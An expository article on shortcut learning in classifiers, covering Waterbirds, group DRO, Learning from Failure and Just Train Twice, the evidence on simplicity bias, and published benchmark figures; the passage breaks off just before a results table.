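# Debiasing by retraining on hard examples, and the assumption that the training data contains counterexamples

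## Shortcuts, counterexamples and worst-group accuracy

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual training procedure doesn't stop it from relying on a feature that goes with the label in those examples but not elsewhere. One family of remedies is retraining on hard examples. An engineer trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Whether the second model drops the unwanted feature depends heavily on what the training data contains.

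The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background alone predicts the label very well.

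| Group | Training images | Rule "water background means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |

Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 images in total and 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on improving the weakest groups without group annotations, lists all four group counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the counts with the class and background names swapped. The way the dataset was originally constructed shows which labelling is correct.

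A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the classifier would be right half the time. However, Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set. By that measure the classifier would still score 95%, despite getting every image wrong in two of the four groups.

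Real networks use the bird to some extent, so their failures are less severe. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on its worst group.

### Terms

The background in Waterbirds is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably when the classifier is used. Many papers call this a spurious feature or a bias attribute. The bird is the *core feature*, which the classifier is meant to use. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse.

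*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) sorts training examples by whether a rule that uses only the shortcut would classify them correctly. Examples the rule gets right are *shortcut-aligned* ("bias-aligned" in the paper), and those it gets wrong are *counterexamples* ("bias-conflicting"). Waterbirds has 4,555 shortcut-aligned training images and 240 counterexamples.

A *group* is a combination of class and shortcut value, such as "waterbird on land", and a *group label* is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For a classifier $f$ and a set of groups $G$, with $n_g$ test examples in group $g$,

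$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\, g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not. The background-only classifier scores zero.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how carefully the network is tuned. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after a search over settings. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% after trying 50 random combinations of settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. All of them trained the same type of network. A method that reaches 85% may therefore be much better than one paper's baseline but no better than another's, so comparisons are only safe within a single paper.

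*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels but uses the uncorrected version, as is standard. Even a few wrong labels could matter in a group of 56 images.

### Group DRO, the method with full information

If every training example has a group label, there is a direct way to attack the problem. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

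$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\, g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $n_g$ now counts training examples. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's current loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network using the loss on an example from that group multiplied by the group's weight. Groups on which the network does badly therefore gain influence during training.

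The table gives their test results in per cent, after tuning both methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO produced these gains only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalizing large parameters. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing for the worst-group objective to improve. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training.

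Group DRO's changing weights also seem to matter. When the same researchers instead fixed each group's weight in inverse proportion to its size, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

Group DRO can still help when the group labels are somewhat inexact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and supplied a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true label and 37.8% for ordinary training. But someone still had to suspect the shortcut and label the whole training set with something close to it. Avoiding that work is the main reason for wanting a method without group labels, and Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on how well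 such a method can be expected to perform.

### Counterexamples and bias-free examples

The literature uses the word "unbiased" in different senses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a University of Tübingen textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), uses "unbiased samples" to mean counterexamples. Nam and colleagues use "unbiased" for an evaluation set with equally many examples of every combination of class and shortcut value. Such a set also contains shortcut-aligned examples, so the word describes the set as a whole, not the individual pictures in it.

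In the strict sense, a *bias-free example* has no shortcut cue, as when a waterbird appears on a blank white background. A waterbird on land does not qualify, because its background is a misleading cue.

Counterexamples and blank pictures affect training differently. A network that relies on the background will tend to misclassify the waterbird on land, so the loss on that image is high and training pushes the network away from using the background. The blank picture pushes the network to learn something about birds, since there is no background to use, but it doesn't penalize using the background in other pictures. A network trained on aligned pictures and blank ones could therefore learn both features and still classify by the background when the two disagree. If a method selects the mistakes of a first model that uses only the background, it will select every counterexample but miss some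 of the blank pictures, because the model can only guess on those and will sometimes be right.

Whether a picture is a counterexample depends on the shortcut being considered. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a model trained to detect cats on a dataset in which cats, dogs and humans often appear together. A picture of a cat and a dog without a human is a counterexample to the shortcut "human, therefore cat", so giving it extra weight helps if the model relies on humans, but makes its bias worse if it relies on dogs. They also describe a case in which the remedy introduces a new shortcut. A dataset shows fish only in the hands of fishermen, and after someone adds pictures of fish in water to break that link, the model learns that water means fish.

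### The other datasets

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets of real photographs or text and two artificial ones recur in this literature. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues still used Waterbirds and the first three datasets below as their standard benchmarks. The counts for those three come from Idrissi and colleagues.

**CelebA** has 162,770 pictures of celebrity faces in its training set, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the shortcut, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men are. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 pictures.

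**MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one.

**CivilComments** is a dataset of online forum comments that the classifier has to label as toxic or not. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race, because 16% of the comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Two versions of the dataset are in use. One merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, and the other keeps eight identities separate, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

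**Colored MNIST** is a set of handwritten digits with added colour. In Nam and colleagues' version, each of the ten digits has its own colour, with slight random variation, and the task is to identify the digit. Between 95% and 99.5% of the 60,000 training images have their digit's colour, and the rest have another digit's colour.

**Corrupted CIFAR-10** applies the same design to small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind is paired with one type of image damage, such as fog, pixelation or blur, and the task is to name the object. The training set has 50,000 images, and Nam and colleagues made two versions with different sets of damage types.

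Artificial datasets let a researcher set the number of counterexamples exactly. When the colour matches the digit in 99.5% of its training images, Colored MNIST has about 300 counterexamples. A classifier that used only colour would score 10% on the balanced evaluation set, because the colour matches the digit in one combination out of ten. Ordinary training scored 77.6% on that set when the colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images, and 35.3% when it matched in 99.5%.

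In the real datasets it is harder to say which examples are the counterexamples. Liu and colleagues treat blond men and non-blond women as the minority groups in CelebA that go against the correlation. But non-blond women are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 examples. Most women in the data are not blond, and neither are most men, so the most accurate rule based on gender alone predicts "not blond" for everyone. That rule misclassifies blond women, whom Liu and colleagues count as aligned with the correlation, and classifies non-blond women correctly.

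MultiNLI is harder to divide into examples for and against the shortcut than Waterbirds, which splits cleanly partly because of how it was constructed. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain a negation word in the second sentence. The shortcut is nearly absent from the rest, so those pairs are closer to bias-free than to aligned with the shortcut or contrary to it. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide the dataset this way.

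### The strategy and what is in dispute

Retraining on hard examples is meant to give much of the benefit of group DRO without group labels on the training set. An engineer first trains a *biased model*, keeping it simple or stopping training early so that it learns the shortcut and little else. The training examples it misclassifies form the *error set*. She then trains the *final model*, the one meant for use, with *upweighting*: she multiplies the loss on each example in the error set by a factor above one, or repeats those examples in the data. In Waterbirds, an ideal biased model would misclassify exactly the 240 counterexamples. A factor of about 19 would then give the 56 waterbirds on land the same total weight as the 1,057 on water, and the 184 landbirds on water the same as the 3,498 on land, so the background would no longer predict the label in the weighted data. Engineers hope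 a real biased model will come close to this ideal because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones.

Supporters and critics differ on four points:

1. **Whether the training data contains counterexamples, and enough of them.** Nam and colleagues assume that it does and hold that this is the case in real applications. Mucsányi and colleagues class the problem as impossible to solve if every training example fits the shortcut and there is no other information to draw on.
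2. **Whether hard examples are counterexamples.** A model can also fail on an example because its class is rare, because the picture is unclear or because the label is wrong.
3. **Whether data alone can show which feature is the shortcut.** The images in Colored MNIST would serve equally well for a task in which colour is the core feature and the digit is the shortcut.
4. **Whether upweighting changes what a network relies on.** A network large enough to memorise its few counterexamples can bring their loss to zero, whatever their weight, and go on using the background for everything else.

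## Why a simple model should fail on the counterexamples

Retraining on hard examples works as intended only if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. If it learns both at the same pace, or the core feature first, an early model's mistakes don't identify the counterexamples. The evidence that networks learn shortcuts first comes from experiments on images, experiments on constructed data where researchers control how simple each feature is, and a 2026 theorem about the earliest stage of training.

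### The same images with the roles swapped

Nam and colleagues tested whether a shortcut always does harm. They trained one network on Colored MNIST to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. They did the same with the objects and the image damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced evaluation set, both for these networks and for networks trained on data without the correlation.

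| Dataset | Feature to predict | Shortcut | Trained without the correlation | Trained with the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 96.41 | 50.34 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 100.0 | 99.97 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | object | damage | 80.00 | 22.72 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | damage | object | 99.62 | 98.34 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | object | damage | 79.65 | 21.07 |
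| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | damage | object | 99.80 | 98.64 |

The correlation between digit and colour lowers accuracy by 46 points when the network has to name the digit, but barely lowers it when the network has to name the colour. Nam and colleagues call a shortcut "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on the balanced set and "benign" if it doesn't. They conclude that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

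The weak point in this argument is that it has no separate measure of "easier" and counts colour as the easier feature because colour does the harm. Nam and colleagues tried to vary the difficulty directly. When they reduced the severity of the damage in the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training's accuracy rose in steps from 22.7% to 35.4%. But milder damage also makes the object easier to see, so the experiment changed both features at once. On Colored MNIST, they varied the random noise in the colours by a factor of ten, and accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) call the premise the "easy-to-learn assumption" and say that the field still needs a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

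The loss curves are more direct evidence, because they show the order in which the model learns. When the shortcut is harmful, the loss on aligned examples falls quickly to near zero. The loss on counterexamples rises at first and starts to fall only once the aligned examples are almost fitted. When the roles are swapped, so that the shortcut is harmless, the two curves are nearly indistinguishable.

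We would expect this rise if the network were learning colour. An untrained network that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on every image. As it learns that red goes with 7, it becomes more confident that a red 3 is a 7. If the probability it assigns to the correct answer drops to 1%, the loss on that image rises to 4.6. Meanwhile, the loss on the aligned images keeps falling, so the counterexamples come to dominate the updates and the network begins to fit them too. The gap between the curves is widest early in training, which is why the method takes the first model's mistakes from that stage.

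Nam and colleagues connect their curves to earlier work by Arpit and colleagues, who trained networks on data with some incorrect labels and found that the networks fitted common patterns first and random labels later. This supports the idea that networks learn hard examples later. It also means that the loss alone may not distinguish a mislabelled image from a counterexample.

### Simple features come first

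Simplicity bias is the usual explanation for this order, but testing it requires a measure of simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) constructed data for which they could define one. They count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a feature alone, and a feature that needs fewer pieces is simpler. A single cut is enough if an input number is negative for one class and positive for the other, but it takes four if the classes alternate in five bands along the number line. Their informal example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple feature that works except on polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary but works on polar bears too.

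In one experiment, each example had 50 features that each predicted the label perfectly. One needed only a single cut, and the rest had five bands. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label, and remeasured the network's performance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, and shuffling all the others made no difference. The same happened with 249 complex features and one simple one. They also proved that, on a stylised dataset, a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the simple feature. Its weights on that feature exceed those on a three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

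They found the same pattern in images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. However, that dataset contained no counterexamples, so relying on the digit did not increase the training loss.

In another experiment, closer to the situation retraining is meant for, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on test data. When the noisy simple feature was included, they used only that feature and scored about 95%, even after a search over training settings. Yet their training accuracy was between 98.4%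 and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the roughly 5% of examples that the simple feature gets wrong one by one, without learning the complex features that would have classified new counterexamples correctly. This supports the premise that networks rely on the simple feature, but it is a bad sign for upweighting, since a final model might also fit its upweighted examples individually.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesised that real shortcuts are simple. They also found that networks ignored complex features entirely, which Nam and colleagues did not see on Colored MNIST. With 99% of the training images aligned, a normally trained network still classified 44.8% of unseen counterexamples correctly, whereas one using only colour would have classified none correctly. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani,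 Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. It offers a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) collects further evidence that networks fit simple examples early and learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. It also finds that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model than another. This complicates the case for retraining, since an early model's mistakes could come from the more complex group, with no shortcut involved.

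### A condition for early separation

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives a condition under which the losses of aligned examples and counterexamples diverge at the start of training. The setup has two classes, $y=\pm 1$, and a fraction $a$ of the training examples is aligned with the shortcut. The core feature has strength $\beta_c$ and the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$, where strength is roughly how fast the network's output responds to a feature during training.

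The *margin* $m$ of an example is the network's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At the start the average margin is zero, which corresponds to a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Fazla and Hashemi show that the margins then begin to change at these rates:

$$\text{aligned: } \tfrac12\big[\beta_c+(2a-1)\beta_s\big],\qquad \text{counterexamples: } \tfrac12\big[\beta_c-(2a-1)\beta_s\big].$$

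The core feature pushes every margin up. The shortcut pushes the margins of aligned examples up and those of counterexamples down. The factor $2a-1$ appears because the network learns the shortcut from all the examples together. The aligned fraction $a$ strengthens the association with the label and the remaining $1-a$ weakens it, which leaves a net effect of $a-(1-a)$. If

$$\beta_s(2a-1)>\beta_c,$$

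the counterexamples' margins start by falling. Theorem 1 of the paper follows from this. For some period at the start of training, the loss at the expected margin is below $\log 2$ for every aligned example and above $\log 2$ for every counterexample.

Waterbirds has $a=0.95$, so the factor is 0.9 and the condition holds if the shortcut is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. With $a=0.6$, the factor is only 0.2 and the shortcut has to be more than five times as strong. Suppose the shortcut is twice as strong, with $\beta_c=1$ and $\beta_s=2$. At $a=0.95$, the margin initially grows at a rate of 1.4 on an aligned example and shrinks at a rate of 0.4 on a counterexample. At $a=0.6$, the margins grow at rates of 0.7 and 0.3, so both kinds of example improve from the start and a loss of $\log 2$ no longer separates them.

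The rarer the counterexamples are, the easier they are to identify from an early model's losses, but the fewer there are to train the final model on.

Results from Vandenhirtz and colleagues are consistent with this. They varied the share of counterexamples in Colored MNIST and compared ordinary training with two methods that upweight hard examples, their own and that of Nam and colleagues. With 1% counterexamples, ordinary training scored 59.4% on the balanced test set, their own method 80.0%, and Nam and colleagues' method 68.9%. With 20%, the scores were 94.9%, 85.2% and 70.2%, respectively. Vandenhirtz and colleagues infer that the easy-to-learn assumption probably fails when counterexamples are that common. That is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because reweighting could have lowered them for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't test Fazla and Hashemi's formula, which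 covers two classes, whereas Colored MNIST has ten.

The theorem also requires a very idealised network. The network is infinitely wide, which puts it in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the mathematics of training is tractable. It has two parts that share no parameters, one receiving only the core feature and the other only the shortcut. Each feature has the same strength in every example, and the result concerns averages over random starting weights. The proof guarantees that the separation lasts for some time but not for how long, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop training. She also can't check the condition in advance on a real dataset, because she doesn't know the two strengths and can't know $a$ without group labels.

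Fazla and Hashemi do have some evidence from a real network. They trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and, every few epochs (passes through the training data), recorded its output for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than that for the bird. According to them, an earlier method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) already uses this order by identifying underrepresented groups early in training and sampling them more often.

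Two extensions in their appendix make the model more realistic. The first gives each example its own core and shortcut strengths. All aligned examples still improve at the start, but so do some counterexamples, such as a very distinctive waterbird on a nondescript patch of land. In this version, an early error set would contain only counterexamples, though not all of them. This result favours supporters, but the model leaves out mislabelled pictures and birds too blurred to recognise.

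The second extension allows several shortcuts. The loss on an example rises at the start only if the shortcuts that mislead on it outweigh the core feature and the remaining shortcuts combined. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and two shortcuts, the background and a photographer's logo, have strengths 3 and 1.5 after multiplication by their factors $2a-1$. On a picture where only the logo misleads, the core feature and background have a combined strength of 4, which outweighs the logo's 1.5, so the loss falls from the start. An early model would therefore fail to flag counterexamples to the weaker shortcut unless the background misleads on them too.

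### What a single loss score hides

Fazla and Hashemi use their theorem to warn about scores that rank training examples by difficulty. Researchers often use such scores, for instance to choose a small subset to train on, and many of the scores rise with the loss. If the shortcut determines whether the loss is high or low, such a score mostly reflects the background rather than the difficulty of the bird itself. A common bird in an unusual place can then score as harder than a rare bird in a typical place.

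Their remedy gives each example a shortcut score and a core score. They train a first network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which pushes the network further towards the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second's output. The combined loss is small where the first network predicts the label confidently, so the second learns mainly from examples whose labels the first predicts poorly. An example's shortcut score is its average loss under the first network, and its core score is its average loss under the second.

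On Waterbirds, where the bird can be cut out of the picture, the shortcut score had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with scores from networks trained on only backgrounds and 0.57 with scores from networks trained on only birds. Since losses are never negative, even unrelated scores would have a positive similarity, so 0.57 doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut score reflects much information about the bird.

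They then use the scores to select 10% of the training data, which is about 480 images for Waterbirds. They first take the examples with high shortcut scores, which should be the counterexamples, and fill the remaining places with aligned examples chosen by core score. If they found all 240 counterexamples, half of the subset would be counterexamples and the background would no longer predict the label.

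The next table gives the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, with classes weighted equally, on the full data and on different 10% subsets. MetaShift contains pictures of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the shortcut. UrbanCars-B has city and country cars pasted onto backgrounds. The "single score" column uses the examples with the highest EL2N scores, a common measure of difficulty based on how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label. The last column uses a subset that includes the counterexamples, identified by group labels, with random aligned examples making up the rest.

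| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Single score | Two scores | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 83.4 | 71.7 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

On Waterbirds, the two-score method raises worst-group accuracy by 10.8 points, but average accuracy falls from 98.0% to 92.8%. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on validation data with group labels, has a slightly higher published worst-group accuracy of 92.1%.

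The Waterbirds row supports the premise. Even the single score beats a random subset by 26 points, as expected if high loss marks the counterexamples. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, however, the single score does worse than random selection. UrbanCars-B has only 400 counterexamples, so at least half of the 800 pictures in a 10% subset are aligned pictures with high scores. Those pictures could be causing the poor result, or the score could be missing counterexamples, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

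Whether the core score helps also depends on the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi used true group labels to find the counterexamples and the core score to choose the aligned examples. This gave 92.1% on Waterbirds, no better than the 92.7% from choosing the aligned examples at random, so nearly all of the gain there seems to come from finding the counterexamples. On Colored MNIST, using the core score instead of a random choice raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.3%, although the lower figure varied a great deal between runs.

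### The feature learned first may be the one that is wanted

All of this evidence concerns which feature a network learns first. The engineer also has to know which feature she wants, and she can't infer that from the order of learning. In Colored MNIST, colour is the easier feature whether it is the shortcut or the right answer. Suppose it is the right answer and 1% of the labels are wrong. The images the network is slow to fit will then tend to be the mislabelled ones, and giving them more weight will train the final model on errors. Nam and colleagues accept that their approach needs some human knowledge here, though they think it takes little effort to provide. Someone has to say whether the network learns the dataset's shortcut before the core feature.

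## Retraining on the mistakes: Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Giving extra weight to misclassified examples is an old idea in machine learning. *Boosting*, which dates from around 1990, trains a sequence of simple classifiers. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples the latest classifier got wrong and trains the next one on the reweighted data. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

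Retraining on hard examples reweights the training data as boosting does, but it uses the first model only to pick out the examples to emphasise and then discards it. On Waterbirds, an ideal first model classifies birds by their background, so giving it a vote in the final prediction would bring back the shortcut that the second model is supposed to avoid. Boosting benefits from a more accurate first classifier, but this method needs the first model to misclassify the counterexamples, because the engineer uses its errors to find them.

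### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains the biased model and the final model side by side. At each step, it draws a small batch of training examples and updates the biased model with a loss that favours easy examples. It then updates the final model with the ordinary loss, multiplying each example's loss by a weight.

The ordinary loss is the cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For the biased model, Nam and colleagues use the *generalised cross-entropy*,

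$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it is simply $1-p$. Its effect on training is easiest to see from the gradient, which determines how far each example moves the parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

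Each example's update is the ordinary update multiplied by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the example's label. With $q=0.7$, the value used in the paper, this factor is 0.93 when $p=0.9$, 0.20 when $p=0.1$, and 0.04 when $p=0.01$.

At the start of training on ten classes, $p$ is about 0.1 for every image, so the factor is about the same for all of them. As the network learns that red goes with 7, the factor rises for red 7s and falls for red 3s, which strengthens the colour rule further. Later in training, red 3s dominate the updates under the ordinary loss. The factor largely prevents this, because a red 3 with $p = 0.01$ has only 4% of the influence it would otherwise have.

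Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this loss in 2018 to stop a network from fitting mislabelled training examples. Nam and colleagues also took the value of $q$ from that work. In effect, their biased model treats counterexamples as if they were labelling errors.

The final model's weight for an example compares the losses of the two networks, with $B$ for the biased model and $D$ for the final ("debiased") one:

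$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D}.$$

The next table works through the formula for two images early in training, with made-up probabilities.

| Image | $p_B$ | $p_D$ | $\mathrm{CE}_B$ | $\mathrm{CE}_D$ | Weight $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Counterexample | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The counterexample has more than eight times the weight of the aligned image. But if 99% of the images are aligned and every image has the values in the table, the counterexamples still have only about 8% of the total weight. The balance improves as the biased model grows more confident. Suppose the biased model later assigns probability 0.999 to the correct label on aligned images and 0.01 on counterexamples, while the final model assigns 0.9 and 0.6. The weights are then about 0.009 and 0.90, and the two kinds of image have roughly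 equal total weight.

Since the weight is a ratio, it equals one half whenever both networks predict an example equally well or equally badly. If the biased model isn't biased enough, the two networks could learn the same things at the same pace. Every example would then get a weight of one half, which amounts to ordinary training with a smaller step size.

Something close to this happened when Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy instead. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced evaluation sets when 99% of the training images were aligned.

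| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure, ordinary loss for biased model | Learning from Failure, generalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34 | 49.90 | 74.01 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72 | 25.15 | 41.37 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71 | 22.90 | 41.29 |

Without the generalised loss, the method gains nothing on Colored MNIST and about two points on the other two datasets. The learning curves suggest this is because a network trained with the ordinary loss partly learns the digits as well as the colours, while one trained with the generalised loss stays close to chance on counterexamples. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the first model from learning the task.

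The final model seems to have largely stopped relying on colour, but it hasn't recovered all of the ability to read digits. On Colored MNIST it classifies 74.2% of unseen counterexamples correctly, almost the same as its score on the balanced set. These two figures imply that it gets only about 72% of aligned images right, while a model trained the ordinary way gets nearly all of them right. Its accuracy is also far below the 96.4% that the same type of network reaches when colour and digit are uncorrelated in the training data.

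Learning from Failure scored higher than group DRO on these artificial datasets. With 99% of images aligned, group DRO reached 71.3% on Colored MNIST and 32.1% on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. Methods without group labels can therefore outperform group DRO, at least as it was trained here.

The gains vary on real photographs. Nam and colleagues tested two tasks on CelebA with gender as the shortcut, and averaged accuracy over the four groups. For hair colour, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, compared with 85.4% for group DRO. For heavy makeup, it rose only from 62.0% to 66.2%, slightly above group DRO's 64.9%. But group DRO did better on the makeup groups that go against the correlation, with 50.2% compared with 45.5%, which fits its focus on the worst group.

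"Learning from Failure" also introduced a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), with photographs of six actions, including climbing, diving and fishing. The 1,941 training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the 654 evaluation images show the actions elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary training to 63.0% with the paper's method. Counterexamples can't easily explain this gain, because the training set was meant to contain none. Perhaps the method put more weight on images in which the place was less obvious.

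The formula for $W$ also leaves out some steps. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the algorithm first smooths each loss over time and divides it by the largest loss in the same class. They propose a simpler weight, $(1-p_B)^q$, which depends only on the biased model and needs neither adjustment. In their own system, with 1% counterexamples, replacing $W$ with the simpler weight raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.0% on Colored MNIST and from 31.6% to 35.2% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. However, their system also includes a component that reconstructs the images, and the original Learning from Failure did better than either version on Corrupted CIFAR-10, at 39.4%.

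### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, uses neither the special loss nor the joint training. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this new set in the ordinary way.

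The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Early stopping serves the same purpose as the generalised cross-entropy in Learning from Failure. A network trained for long enough could fit every example, leaving the error set empty. With $\lambda=1$, the method reduces to ordinary training.

The best settings differ a lot between datasets. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues stopped training the biased model after 60 epochs and set $\lambda$ to 100. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, they stopped after one epoch and set $\lambda$ to 50. On the two text datasets, they stopped after two epochs and set $\lambda$ to 6. They chose these values by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the method still needs group labels for that set.

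The factor of 100 on Waterbirds is much larger than the roughly 19 that would balance the data if the error set were exactly the 240 counterexamples. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, the error set has about 257 images, around 5% of the training set. Repeating each one 100 times raises their share to about 85% of the examples in each epoch, so the final model trains mostly on a few hundred images. Liu and colleagues also used a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters, which should make it harder for the network to memorise the repeated images.

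The next table gives test accuracy in per cent on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

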